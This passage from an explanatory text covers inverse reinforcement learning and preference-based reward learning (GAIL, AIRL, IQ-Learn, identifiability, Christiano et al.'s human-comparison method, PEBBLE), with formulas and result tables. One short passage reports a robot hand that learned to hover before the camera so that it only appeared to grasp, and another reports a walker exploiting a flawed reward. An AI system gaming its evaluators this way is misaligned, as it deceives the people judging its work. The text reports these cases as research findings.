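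GAIL did well as an imitation method. Ho and Ermon tested it on nine simulated control tasks, with demonstrations from policies they had trained on the true rewards. On the harder locomotion tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance. On Humanoid, where a simulated human body has to walk, it matched the demonstrator with every amount of data they tried, while behavioral cloning never got above 60% of the demonstrator's performance. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one task, Reacher.

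GAIL reduces the number of demonstrations needed more than it reduces the number of interactions with the environment. It needed about as many interactions as ordinary reinforcement learning had needed to train the demonstrators from the true reward. This amounts to solving one full reinforcement learning problem instead of many, which is a large reduction in simulation but still a lot of interaction for a physical robot.

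### Recovering a reward with AIRL

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) keeps the alternating updates but builds the discriminator so that a reward survives them. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the form

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s))

where f is a trained network and π(a|s) is the imitator's known probability of taking action a. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s, a) − log π(a|s). When imitation succeeds, D is again 0.5 everywhere, but this now means that exp(f(s, a)) equals π(a|s). So f is the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities, and it still distinguishes good actions from bad ones.

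An earlier proposal applied the same idea to whole trajectories. As Yu and colleagues explain, this makes the updates very noisy, so AIRL compares single steps.

A reward of log π(a|s) has its own problem, which is that it depends on the building's layout as well as the goal. In the maximum entropy model, it equals the advantage Q(s, a) − V(s), the value of taking an action minus the value of the state. Suppose the coffee robot can reach the office in two moves by turning left or in three by turning right. The office is worth 10, the discount factor is 0.9, and the entropy terms are small enough to ignore. The start is then worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. Turning left and then continuing forward each have an advantage of 0. Turning right leads to a state that is also worth 8.1, so its advantage is 0.9 × 8.1 − 8.1 = −0.81.

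If a wall then blocks the left corridor, the old advantages still give 0 for turning left and for each step forward into the wall. The right-hand route gives −0.81, so a robot that optimises this reward will push against the wall forever.

To avoid this, Fu and colleagues split f into two networks:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The last two terms are potential-based shaping with potential h. In a deterministic environment, the advantage is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), which has the same form. If the true reward depends only on the state and the environment also meets a technical condition on how its states connect, then g recovers the true reward and h recovers the values, each up to a constant. The designer can then discard h and train a new agent on g. In the example, g would equal 10 at the office and 0 elsewhere, up to a constant, and the robot would take the right-hand route.

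The restriction to states matters because a network that also took the action as input could learn the shaped reward by itself. In a test with small random environments, the state-only version recovered the true reward. The version that also took actions as input recovered the advantages, and after the transition probabilities changed, agents trained on it did only slightly better than random agents.

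In a harder transfer test, Fu and colleagues learned a reward from a simulated four-legged "ant" running forwards. They then disabled and shrank two of its legs and trained a new policy on that reward.

| What they transferred to the damaged ant | Score |
|---|---|
| GAIL's policy | −58.8 |
| Reward from the whole-trajectory method, state-only | −43.4 |
| Reward from AIRL, state-only | 130.3 |
| The true reward | 315.5 |

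With AIRL's reward, the ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its two working legs, but it scored less than half of what it did with the true reward. With the alternatives, it failed to move forwards. Restricting the reward to depend only on the state can also hurt ordinary imitation. On a running task called Half-Cheetah, the state-only version of AIRL scored 892 and the unrestricted version 1,840, perhaps because the true reward penalises effort, which depends on the actions.

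### IQ-Learn: one function for both

Adversarial training is often unstable, because each network's target moves whenever the other changes. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, removed the separate reward network. In the maximum entropy model, the Q-values already determine the policy, and a rearrangement of the Bellman equation shows that they also determine the reward:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × the expected value of V(s′)

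where V(s) is the log of the sum of exp(Q(s, a)) over all actions. IQ-Learn therefore trains a single network for Q. Leaving out a penalty on large rewards, it maximises

average of Q(s, a) − γV(s′) over the demonstrations − (1 − γ) × average V at the starting states

The first term is the demonstrator's average reward. The second is what the best policy for that reward would achieve, including its entropy bonus. Training makes the first term as large as possible relative to the second. With a finite set of actions, the algorithm trains only the Q-values. With continuous actions, the sum inside V is hard to compute, so the algorithm alternates between training the Q-values and training a policy network, though the Q-values determine what that network should learn.

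Garg and colleagues compared methods on simulated tasks with a single demonstration each:

| Task | GAIL | IQ-Learn | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,253 | 3,546 | 3,533 |
| Half-Cheetah | 3,080 | 5,077 | 5,098 |
| Ant | 2,299 | 4,363 | 4,700 |
| Humanoid | 233 | 5,227 | 5,313 |

GAIL had matched the demonstrator on Humanoid in Ho and Ermon's experiments, so its score of 233 is probably partly due to the single demonstration or the implementation. Even so, the gap is wide on three of the four tasks. IQ-Learn also worked from images, reaching the demonstrator's level on the Atari game Space Invaders with 20 demonstrations.

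On Hopper, the recovered reward had a correlation of 0.99 with the true one. However, Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards depend on the environment's transitions and don't transfer easily. As the blocked corridor shows, a reward can be accurate in the environment where the agent learned it and still mislead an agent elsewhere.

### Starting from the demonstrator's states

All these methods still require exploration. Swamy and colleagues reduce it by using the demonstrations to learn which states a good policy passes through. Their algorithms place the agent in a state from a demonstration, let it try an action, and then have it follow its policy to the end of the task. An agent that starts one step from the office quickly discovers the last move, and it discovers earlier moves the same way from earlier points on the route, without having to find the office by wandering.

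The number of interactions per round then grows polynomially with the task length T, roughly as T³, instead of exponentially. Despite the paper's title, the agent still improves its policy by trial and error, but it no longer has to search the whole environment.

This practice can also find safer actions that cloning misses. In one of their examples, an agent moves along three rows and loses reward only in the bottom one. The demonstrator always stays in the middle row. Suppose the agent's policy for the second step sometimes slips down a row. A cloned first step copies the demonstrator and goes straight ahead, so a slip then takes the agent into the bottom row. An agent that plays out the rest of the run learns to move up first, so a slip only takes it back to the middle row, where it loses no reward.

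However, an agent trained only from the demonstrator's states may not know what to do elsewhere, so in the worst case its errors again grow as εT². Swamy and colleagues therefore start some runs from demonstrated states and others from the task's usual starting states. In their experiments, this mixed method learned faster than standard adversarial imitation in four of five environments. Starting half the runs from demonstrated states worked best for walking, while starting all of them there worked best for mazes, where exploration is harder. The method requires putting the agent into any chosen state, which is possible in most simulators but usually not in the physical world.

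### Google Maps

Road networks are easier in one respect, because the planner knows where every road leads, but they are very large. In the Google Maps study, Barnes and colleagues found that probabilistic models did better than maximum margin planning in smaller comparisons, then learned rewards for a worldwide network with hundreds of millions of states and recorded trips. They compressed the road graph and divided the world into regions that computers could process in parallel. They also limited the most computationally demanding planning to the first stretch of a route, where their method uses a probabilistic policy, and used a faster shortest-path calculation for the rest. The length of the first stretch sets the balance between accuracy and computation.

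The final system raised the share of trips that exactly matched the suggested route by 16% for cars and 24% for two-wheelers, compared with the existing Google Maps routing. This is strong evidence that inferred rewards can work at scale when the transitions are known. It is weaker evidence for robots, which have to learn the effects of their actions.

### Learning on a real robot by watching

Until recently, inverse reinforcement learning needed too much practice for most physical robots, often thousands of attempts. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues, 2026) reduced this to under 40 minutes for a pick-and-place task. The robot received recordings of the demonstrator's sensor readings but not its actions, and started with no pre-trained networks or simulator.

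The reward network scores changes from one observation to the next. Training raises its scores for changes in the demonstrations and lowers them for changes in the robot's own experience. Meanwhile, the robot learns a world model, a network that predicts the outcome of each action. Before acting, the robot generates many plans, predicts their outcomes, and favours those with the highest estimated return. The world model lets the robot learn more from each attempt, and planning helps it adapt to a reward that changes throughout training.

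Han and colleagues trained the system three times on each task and ran 50 test trials per task. They compared it with a strong cloning method that also used the demonstrator's actions.

| Task | Best saved version | Final version | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block | 100% | 62% | 94% |
| Pick and place | 82% | 68% | 12% |
| Put a mug on a plate | 55% | 35% | 34% |

A reinforcement learning method given both rewards and demonstrated actions scored 0% on all three tasks with the same amount of practice, though it might have succeeded with more. Versions of the new system without a world model also failed on the real robots.

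The headline figure of 82% comes from the best version saved during training, which the researchers identified by testing the saved versions. Someone without those test results would have to use the final version, which still does far better than cloning at picking and placing, equally well on the mug, and much worse at pushing a block. Cloning seems to suffice for the block because the task is simple and the starting positions resemble those in the demonstrations. In picking and placing, a robot can miss its grasp, and the cloned policy tends to carry on as if it were holding the object. The new system did this too at first, but after about ten minutes of practice it learned to try the grasp again.

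Experience from one task also helped with the next. After learning to push a block one way, the robot needed 20 minutes to reach 90% success at pushing it the opposite way, compared with 50 minutes to reach 88% from scratch. This transfer differs from AIRL's because the robot received new demonstrations and kept training its reward network. The experiment shows that the networks are a useful starting point, but not that the old reward would have been correct for a new situation.

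The robot could also learn to push the block using video from a single fixed camera, succeeding 63% of the time, compared with 26% for cloning. This approach might eventually let robots learn from ordinary videos of people, but the videos used here showed the robot itself. A person also had to reset the objects between attempts, and all the tasks involved one arm at a table.

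## What can demonstrations not reveal about the reward?

Even if a designer had unlimited demonstrations, and so knew exactly how often a person takes each action in each state, the inferred reward could be wrong for two separate reasons. Several rewards may explain the behaviour equally well, which is a problem of identifiability. The behavioural model may also be false, in which case a reward that fits the data perfectly may still not be the person's.

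### Different rewards, same behaviour

A robot can step left or right in a corridor of five cells, with an office at the right end. A step into an end wall leaves it where it is. One reward function gives 1 for every step that ends in the office. Another gives 1 for every step right, including pushes against the wall. The best policy under both is to step right every time, so a perfect demonstrator behaves the same way under either. If the office moves to the left end, a robot with the first reward goes left, while a robot with the second pushes against the right-hand wall forever.

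A demonstrator who makes mistakes gives more away. Suppose the person follows the Boltzmann model with a discount factor of 0.9 and a temperature of 1. The chance of a step left is then:

| Reward | Leftmost cell | Second | Third | Fourth | Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per step that ends in the office | 33% | 18% | 15% | 13% | 27% |
| 1 per step right | 27% | 27% | 27% | 27% | 27% |

With enough data, we can tell these two rewards apart by the pattern of mistakes, but other pairs remain indistinguishable. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out exactly which pairs remain so under the three standard behavioural models: optimal behaviour, the Boltzmann model and maximum causal entropy.

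Under all of the models, potential-based shaping leaves demonstrations unchanged. So does redistribution over next states, which changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes but keeps their average. Suppose a faulty lift stops at the second or third floor with equal probability. Rewards of 10 and 0 for the two floors average 5, as do rewards of 0 and 10, so people use the lift equally often in both cases. Redistribution can also change the rewards for transitions that never happen. A reward for walking through a wall, however large, has no effect on behaviour until a change to the environment, such as a new door, makes that transition possible.

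| Change to the reward | Optimal demonstrator | Boltzmann or maximum causal entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | Invisible | Invisible |
| Redistribution over next states | Invisible | Invisible |
| Multiplication by a positive constant | Invisible | Visible if the level of randomness is known |
| Any other change that keeps the same best actions | Invisible | Visible |

This ambiguity is mostly harmless in the environment where the person acted. If the behavioural model is correct, rewards that fit a Boltzmann or maximum causal entropy demonstrator all rank policies in the same order. Rewards that fit an optimal demonstrator have the same optimal policies but may rank the others differently.

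The guarantee ends when the environment changes. If a mechanic fixes the lift so that it always stops at the third floor, one of the two rewards above makes the ride worth 10 and the other makes it worth nothing. A change in the discount factor causes similar trouble, because shaping cancels out only at the discount factor it was built for. A reward with shaping for γ₁ can be rewritten as

R + γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = R + [γ₂Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′)

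For an agent with discount factor γ₂, the part in square brackets is shaping and doesn't change the optimal policy, but the last term can. If the kitchen has a potential of 10,000 and everywhere else has zero, changing the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.94 adds a reward of 100 for every step that ends in the kitchen. A robot that earns 10 for delivering coffee would then never leave the kitchen. Skalse and Abate proved that even a tiny change in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can put the learned reward as far from the true one as their distance measure allows. This is a worst case, and an algorithm that prefers small rewards probably won't choose such a large potential, though the demonstrations don't rule it out.

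### Watching the same reward in a second setting

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, counted what is missing when the demonstrator follows the maximum causal entropy model and the reward depends on the state and action. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk unknown entries. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. The other n are the values of the states. For any choice of values v, exactly one reward produces both those values and the observed policy:

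R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × the expected value of v(s′)

where λ is the weight on randomness. In the corridor, the reward has ten entries and the policy supplies five numbers.

A second demonstrator with the same reward but a different discount factor can supply the missing information. If a patient person and an impatient person like an action equally, its reward is probably immediate, but if only the patient person likes it, the reward comes later.

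The proof is short for a world of two rooms, a kitchen and an office, where people choose their next room freely. Suppose two candidate rewards each explain both people's choices. By the formula above, the difference between the candidates equals w(s) − γ₁w(s′) for one person and u(s) − γ₂u(s′) for the other, so these expressions are equal for every s and s′. Changing only s shows that w and u change by the same amount, d, from kitchen to office. Changing only s′ shows that γ₁d = γ₂d. Since the discount factors differ, d is zero, and the two candidates differ only by a constant.

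The same approach works with two sets of transition probabilities, provided that the actions have sufficiently different effects in the two environments. The approach also needs good data, because small errors in the estimated policies can grow large. With discount factors of 0.95 and 0.94, the last step of the proof amounts to dividing by 0.01, which can magnify these errors about a hundredfold. It also requires knowing that the reward is the same in both settings, which is more plausible for one person before and after a corridor closes than for two different people.

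Cao and colleagues also showed that a deadline can help, because the way a person with an unchanging reward acts differently as time runs out carries information about that reward. In the corridor, many runs of five steps from the leftmost cell would be enough to identify the reward up to a constant, if the designer knows what the final position is worth.

Assuming that the reward depends only on the state, as AIRL does, reduces ambiguity in some environments but not in others. On a chequered floor where every step leads to a tile of the other colour, adding c to the reward on black tiles and subtracting c/γ on white tiles changes no decision, so even a state-only reward remains ambiguous.

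### Fixing part of the reward by assumption

Economists met the same problem in dynamic discrete choice, the study of how people make repeated choices whose effects carry into the future. They usually solve it by assuming that the reward for one action in each state is known. This gives n extra numbers, exactly as many as are missing.

Rawat and Rust describe how Lee and colleagues (2026) used this to study readers of serial fiction, who decide after each chapter whether to pay for the next. Lee and colleagues set the reward for quitting to zero and assumed no further rewards after it. This separates a reader's enjoyment of the current chapter from their hope for later ones. They then used the resulting rewards to compare pricing schemes.

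Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumption is wrong, the model still fits the observed choices perfectly but may predict the wrong response to a new environment. Some predictions don't depend on the assumption. For example, if a city adds a known toll to a road and nothing else changes, every shaped version of the drivers' reward predicts the same response, because the shaping still cancels. If the city closes the road instead, the predictions can differ.

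### Keeping every reward that fits

Another option is to keep the whole feasible reward set, meaning every reward consistent with the demonstrations, instead of choosing one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) extended this to several imperfect demonstrators. For each demonstrator, the designer specifies a bound ε on how far their expected return falls short of the best possible, and the method keeps the rewards that satisfy every bound. With a finite number of states, these conditions are linear, so a linear programme can search the set.

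Several imperfect demonstrators can together reveal more about the reward than any one of them knows. If one person knows a shortcut in the east of a city and another knows one in the west, a reward that makes both of them nearly optimal may also favour a route that uses both shortcuts. Kim and colleagues tested this on a 20 by 20 grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew exactly one. They measured the gap between the truly optimal policy's return and the best possible return under the inferred reward, so zero would be perfect. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the gap for their method fell from 0.389 to 0.043. The gap for a maximum entropy method barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method gives high reward to whatever people do often, and most of the demonstrators did not use most of the shortcuts.

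A similar experiment used a small language model and five arithmetic tools, with demonstrators who could each use only one tool correctly. The trained model had to score a correct sequence of tool calls above a nearly correct one. It did so 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with five, while the maximum entropy method averaged 32%.

Keeping a set of rewards does not remove the ambiguity. A constant reward still satisfies every bound, so Kim and colleagues had to choose one reward at the end, and they took the one that most favoured the demonstrators over a deliberately poor policy. The bounds are also hard to know in practice. If they are too tight they can exclude the true reward, and if they are too loose they exclude very little.

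### Which errors can a behavioural model tolerate?

All of these remedies assume something about how people choose, even if only how far their choices are from optimal. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how wrong that assumption can be before an algorithm, even with unlimited data, infers a reward with different consequences from the true one.

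| Assumed model | Errors that still give the right optimal policies | Errors that still give the right ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann | Any, if every action has some chance and the best action in each state is the most likely | Wrong level of randomness only |
| Maximum causal entropy | Wrong level of randomness, and some others with no simple description | Wrong level of randomness only |

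Suppose a demonstrator takes the best route 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random between a slightly slower route and a staircase that would wreck a robot. An algorithm based on the Boltzmann model correctly infers that the best route has the highest reward. But the other two appear equally often in the demonstrations, so it infers that they are equally bad. If the best route closes, the learned reward gives the robot no preference for the slower route over the staircase.

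None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor. Suppose a person can have poor coffee now, worth 6, or good coffee in ten steps, worth 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, the good coffee is worth only about 3.5 now, which is about 2.5 less than the poor coffee. An observer can infer this difference from how often the person chooses each one. If the observer knows that the good coffee is worth 10 but assumes a discount factor of 0.99, they will calculate that it is worth about 9.0 now and conclude that the poor coffee is worth about 11.6. A robot with this reward will fetch the poor coffee even when both are equally close.

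This matters because designers often choose the discount factor fairly arbitrarily. Psychologists have also found that a hyperbola fits people's discounting better than any constant factor does, so for many people there may be no correct value.

The models are just as sensitive to wrong transition probabilities. A person who doesn't know that a coffee machine is broken will walk to it anyway. An observer who assumes the person knows it is broken may conclude that being near the machine is itself rewarding to them.

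In 2023 Skalse and Abate tested only whether the learned reward had exactly the right optimal policies or ranking of policies, and they expected a nearly correct discount factor to give nearly correct results. In 2024 they measured the size of the errors and found that even a slightly wrong discount factor or transition function can cause very large ones. These are again worst cases over all possible rewards, and knowing more about the task can rule them out. For example, if only one transition earns any reward, a wrong discount factor does not change which policies are best.

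### Can behaviour separate reward from irrationality?

Armstrong and Mindermann argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that behaviour alone is not enough to learn both the reward and the behavioural model, so learning the model from the same data cannot replace assuming one.

We can model a person's behaviour as the output of a planner, a procedure that takes a reward and returns a policy. A rational planner with reward R picks the actions with the highest return. An anti-rational planner picks the actions with the lowest return, so with reward −R it picks the same actions as the rational planner. A person who walks to the office every morning may therefore be a rational planner who likes the office or an anti-rational planner who hates it. Both explanations imply the same behaviour in every environment and at every discount factor,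 so observing a second setting, which helped Cao and colleagues, does not distinguish them.

Other explanations fit the demonstrations equally well. The person may get a reward for whatever they happen to do, or they may have no preferences and follow fixed habits. If the choice of planner is unrestricted, any reward is compatible with any behaviour.

Preferring the simplest explanation, the Occam's razor of the title, barely distinguishes the rational explanation from the anti-rational one, because two extra minus signs turn a computer program for the first into a program for the second. A realistic account of human psychology, with separate parts for forgetfulness, temptation and so on, may also be longer than "this person wants to do exactly what they do." Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that an algorithm needs assumptions about people that it cannot learn from their behavior.

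Assuming that people are usually more likely to choose what is better for them rules out the anti-rational case. This is a very weak assumption, and every standard model already makes it. It is reasonable for someone fetching coffee, but it helps less with someone who eats crisps every night and says they wish they didn't. This behaviour could be modelled as a preference for crisps or as a failure of self-control, and both models are consistent with the person usually choosing what is better for them.

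Another reply is to learn people's biases from tasks where their reward is not in doubt. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study by Anderson and colleagues of professional tennis players, who can safely be assumed to want to win the game. With the reward fixed, the researchers could infer what the players believed about their chances from their choices of serve. A designer could then apply the learned behavioural model to tasks with unknown rewards, if people have the same biases in both.

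Shah and colleagues (2019) tested a version of this idea by learning the behavioural model and the reward in two separate steps. According to Skalse and Abate, they concluded that the approach has significant practical difficulties. Researchers can also build known biases into the model by hand. Skalse and Abate report that Chan and colleagues (2021) did this with several models from psychology, and found that wrong models could cause large errors in the reward but that the errors shrank as the models improved. So Armstrong and Mindermann's argument rules out learning both the behavioural model and the reward from behaviour without assumptions, but it still allows learning with assumptions that are roughly right.

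### When the records leave something out

People can also look irrational because the observer has less information than they had. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors who always choose treatment A for low blood pressure and treatment B for high blood pressure. If a quarter of patients have low blood pressure and the records omit blood pressure, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning may infer that B is better and that doctors are wrong a quarter of the time.

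The method estimates how much information would have to be missing for the doctors to be right. It first fits one reward to all the records and freezes it. It then adjusts the reward for each patient, by as little as possible, to make the doctors' actions look close to optimal. The total size of the adjustments is the estimate. In a simulated navigation task, the average size was about 1.2 when one hidden yes-or-no fact was behind the choices, and 2.7 when there were two independent hidden facts.

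They also applied the method to intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure. When the algorithm had only the time since admission, the average adjustment was 13.7. Adding measurements that carry little information about treatment left it almost unchanged, at 13.6, but adding all 14 recorded clinical variables reduced it to 5.6. With the full records, the adjustments raised the share of treatment decisions that the model matched from 63% to 89%. That increase is weak evidence by itself, because the method fits the adjustments to each patient's own treatment, and the change in their size is more informative.

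The estimate assumes that the doctors' decisions are sound. If a doctor makes a real mistake, the method attributes it to missing information. The ordinary method makes the opposite error and treats missing information as a mistake. The records alone are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

### People who are trying to teach

The standard models also assume that demonstrators are simply doing the task, when many of them know that someone is learning from them. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, modelled a teacher who chooses a path according to how strongly it would lead an observer to infer the right reward:

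P(path | R) ∝ P(observer infers R | path)^α

With a larger α, the teacher concentrates more on the most informative paths. If a grid has three possible goals, the teacher avoids a path that starts out towards two of them, even if it is just as short.

In their first experiment, 60 people moved through such a grid. Half earned a bonus for reaching the goal, and the others earned one if a partner could learn the goal from watching them. For each of two goals, the researchers counted how many of three trials ended with the more informative approach. People who were teaching averaged 1.82 such trials, and people who were only doing the task averaged 1.05.

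The second experiment, also with 60 people, used coloured tiles that were either safe or carried a two-point penalty. People who were only doing the task took efficient routes. Teachers made detours over several safe colours and sometimes went back and forth between them, revisiting tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the others. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm recovered the true rewards more accurately from the teachers' paths, although it modelled everyone as just doing the task.

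So a false behavioural model can sometimes do better than a true one, if the person departs from the false model in a helpful direction. It probably also helped that the algorithm could not give a positive reward to any tile except the goal. Without that limit, it might have inferred that people who kept returning to the safe tiles enjoyed standing on them.

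## How is a reward learned from comparisons between behaviours?

Every method described so far needs someone who can do the task. Nobody can steer the joints of a simulated one-legged robot through a backflip, but most people can watch two attempts and tell which came closer. Preference-based reward learning fits a reward function to such judgements, so the person only has to recognise good behaviour.

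People could also score each attempt, but it is hard to remember an hour later what a score of 6 meant. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Most later work builds on the paper's method.

Its precursors handled smaller problems. In 2009, Knox and Stone's TAMER fitted a reward model to a person's numerical feedback, on tasks that an agent can learn quickly. In 2012, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag used comparisons of whole trajectories to learn a reward that was a weighted sum of hand-coded features. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, also in 2012, compared short segments of trajectories, but a computer simulated the person's answers.

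Christiano and colleagues wanted to train deep networks, which can need thousands of hours of experience. Nobody can watch that much, so in their method a person judges less than 1% of it. Those judgements are used to train another network, called a reward model, which supplies the reward for all of the experience.

### Three processes at once

The method runs three processes side by side:

1. The agent acts and uses ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise the predicted reward.
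2. The system takes pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the agent's trajectories. A person answers that one is better, that they tie, or that it is impossible to tell.
3. Supervised learning fits the reward model to the answers so far.

Because the reward changes while the agent is learning, Christiano and colleagues chose reinforcement learning algorithms that cope well with such changes. They also removed other clues about the task. Ending a run when the robot falls over would reveal that falling matters, so they did not end runs early. In Atari games, they blacked out the on-screen score.

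### From an answer to a loss

Let S₁ and S₂ be the sums of the predicted rewards over the two clips. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that the person prefers the first clip:

P = exp(S₁) / (exp(S₁) + exp(S₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(S₁ − S₂)))

This applies the Boltzmann model's exponential rule to a choice between two clips. Chess ratings similarly use the difference between two players' ratings to predict who wins. The model assumes that people judge a clip by its summed reward, which may not be true.

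The formula also implies that people almost never choose a much worse clip, but people can press the wrong key by mistake. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, which changes the probability from P to 0.9P + 0.05.

Suppose the predicted rewards sum to 3 for the first clip and 1 for the second. Then P = 1 / (1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.881, and the allowance for random answers lowers it to 0.843. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's answer. It is −ln 0.843 ≈ 0.17 if the person prefers the first clip and −ln 0.157 ≈ 1.85 if they prefer the second. A tie counts as half of each answer, for a loss of about 1.01, and "can't tell" answers are not used in training.

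Training then adjusts the network to reduce the loss. The expected answer widens the gap between the sums a little, and the unexpected one narrows it. Differentiating the loss shows that the unexpected answer has about five times as much influence on the gap.

The allowance matters most when the gap is large. If the sums differ by 10 and the person picks the lower one, the loss without the allowance is 10, and that single answer strongly influences the network. With the allowance, the loss cannot exceed −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0, and training in effect treats the answer as a slip that has almost no influence.

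It takes many comparisons to infer which moments in a clip led people to prefer it. If people keep preferring clips in which a robot picks up a cup, whatever else the clips contain, the fitted model assigns a high reward to the pick-up. The zero point of the reward remains arbitrary, because adding a constant to every step's reward does not change the difference in total reward between two clips of equal length. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the predicted rewards to a mean of zero and a fixed standard deviation before training the agent.

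### Choosing which clips to show

A person's time is limited, so it makes sense to ask about informative pairs of behaviours. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward networks, each on a different random resample of the answers, and used their average as the reward. The system drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and asked the person about those on which the networks' predictions varied most.

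If the three networks predict that the person will prefer the first clip with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the person's answer will show that at least one of them is wrong. If all three predict 0.5, the clips may be equally good, so the pair on which the networks disagree is the better one to ask about.

This rule is crude, since the networks may disagree about behaviour that doesn't matter for the task. When Christiano and colleagues used random selection instead, performance improved on some tasks.

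### What the experiments found

For the main experiments, the researchers hired contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. The contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, and each task needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. For reference, the researchers also trained agents on simulated answers, which always favoured the clip with the higher true reward.

On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 labels nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 simulated labels, they slightly outperformed those agents, perhaps because the learned reward gave more guidance along the way. Human labels ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful, depending on the task. The human results are less certain because they come from a single run per task and one of the researchers labelled two of the tasks.

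On the Ant task, human labels did clearly better than simulated ones. The contractors' instructions made standing upright the first priority and speed the tie-breaker, which turned out to be useful reward shaping. The designers were therefore still specifying part of the reward, in English, through these instructions.

The seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons per game:

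| Game | Result |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Simulated labels matched or came close to the true reward with 3,300 labels |
| Seaquest, Qbert | Simulated labels nearly caught up, but more slowly; with human labels, the Qbert agent never beat the first level |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Simulated labels never caught up, though the agents improved a lot |
| Enduro | Human labels beat the true reward |

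Enduro is a racing game that gives points for overtaking, which an agent seldom manages by chance. The contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, so the agent had something to learn from before it could overtake. In most games, human labels did about as well as the same number of simulated labels or slightly worse, and often matched the results from 40% fewer simulated labels.

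The researchers then taught behaviours that had no existing reward function, giving the feedback themselves. The one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. A two-legged robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and a car in Enduro learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), writing a reward for the backflip by hand took two hours and produced a less elegant flip. The method's developers judged the elegance themselves, and the comparison leaves out the work of building the labelling system. Still, it supports the claim that some behaviours are easier to recognise than to define.

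But a person can judge only what the clip shows. OpenAI also describes a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The researchers fixed this by adding lines to the scene that made depth easier to see.

### Which parts mattered

Christiano and colleagues tested their method by removing one part at a time, using simulated labels. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the same volley went on indefinitely. Early clips come from an agent that plays almost at random, so they rarely show the situations that a better player reaches. People therefore have to keep comparing new clips as the agent improves.

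Comparing clips worked much better than comparing single frames on the robot tasks. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per comparison but less per frame, and people needed time to understand even a very short clip. The researchers therefore used the shortest clips for which viewing time grew in proportion to length. On the robot tasks, fitting the reward to comparisons also worked much better than fitting it to exact scores for each clip. In Atari, neither method was consistently better.

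At 2017 prices, labels cost about as much as computing. Christiano and colleagues estimated $36 for 5,000 labels at the US minimum wage and $25 for a day of training on one game. But labelling still takes a person a few hours per task, which is a lot for someone who wants to teach a robot twenty tasks.

### Getting more from each label

An untrained agent only twitches, so early questions are often wasted on pairs of clips where neither is better. The 2017 method also discarded experience quickly, because the rewards attached to old experience came from an outdated reward model. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) addressed both problems.

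Their agent first explores for 10,000 steps without a teacher. Its reward at each step is the logarithm of the distance between its current state and the k-th nearest state it has visited, which encourages it to reach unfamiliar states. This makes the first clips the teacher sees varied enough to compare. Afterwards, whenever the reward model changes, the algorithm recalculates the reward for every stored step, so the agent can keep learning from all its past experience.

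With 1,400 labels from a scripted teacher, a program that answers from the true reward, PEBBLE performed as well as training on the true reward in three walking and running tasks. Lee and colleagues' updated version of the 2017 method did worse than the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward, even with as many as 2,100 labels. The researchers also acted as teachers themselves, using 50 comparisons to teach the one-legged robot a backflip and 200 to teach a four-legged robot to wave a leg. They used another 200 to fix a flaw in a benchmark's hand-written reward, under which a two-legged walker had earned the maximum score while using only one leg.

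Handling objects takes many more labels. In *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022) ran PEBBLE with a scripted teacher on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. PEBBLE closed a door every time after 1,000 labels, but swept an object into a hole only 80% of the time after 10,000. At the contractors' pace, a person would need 8 to 14 hours to give 10,000 labels.

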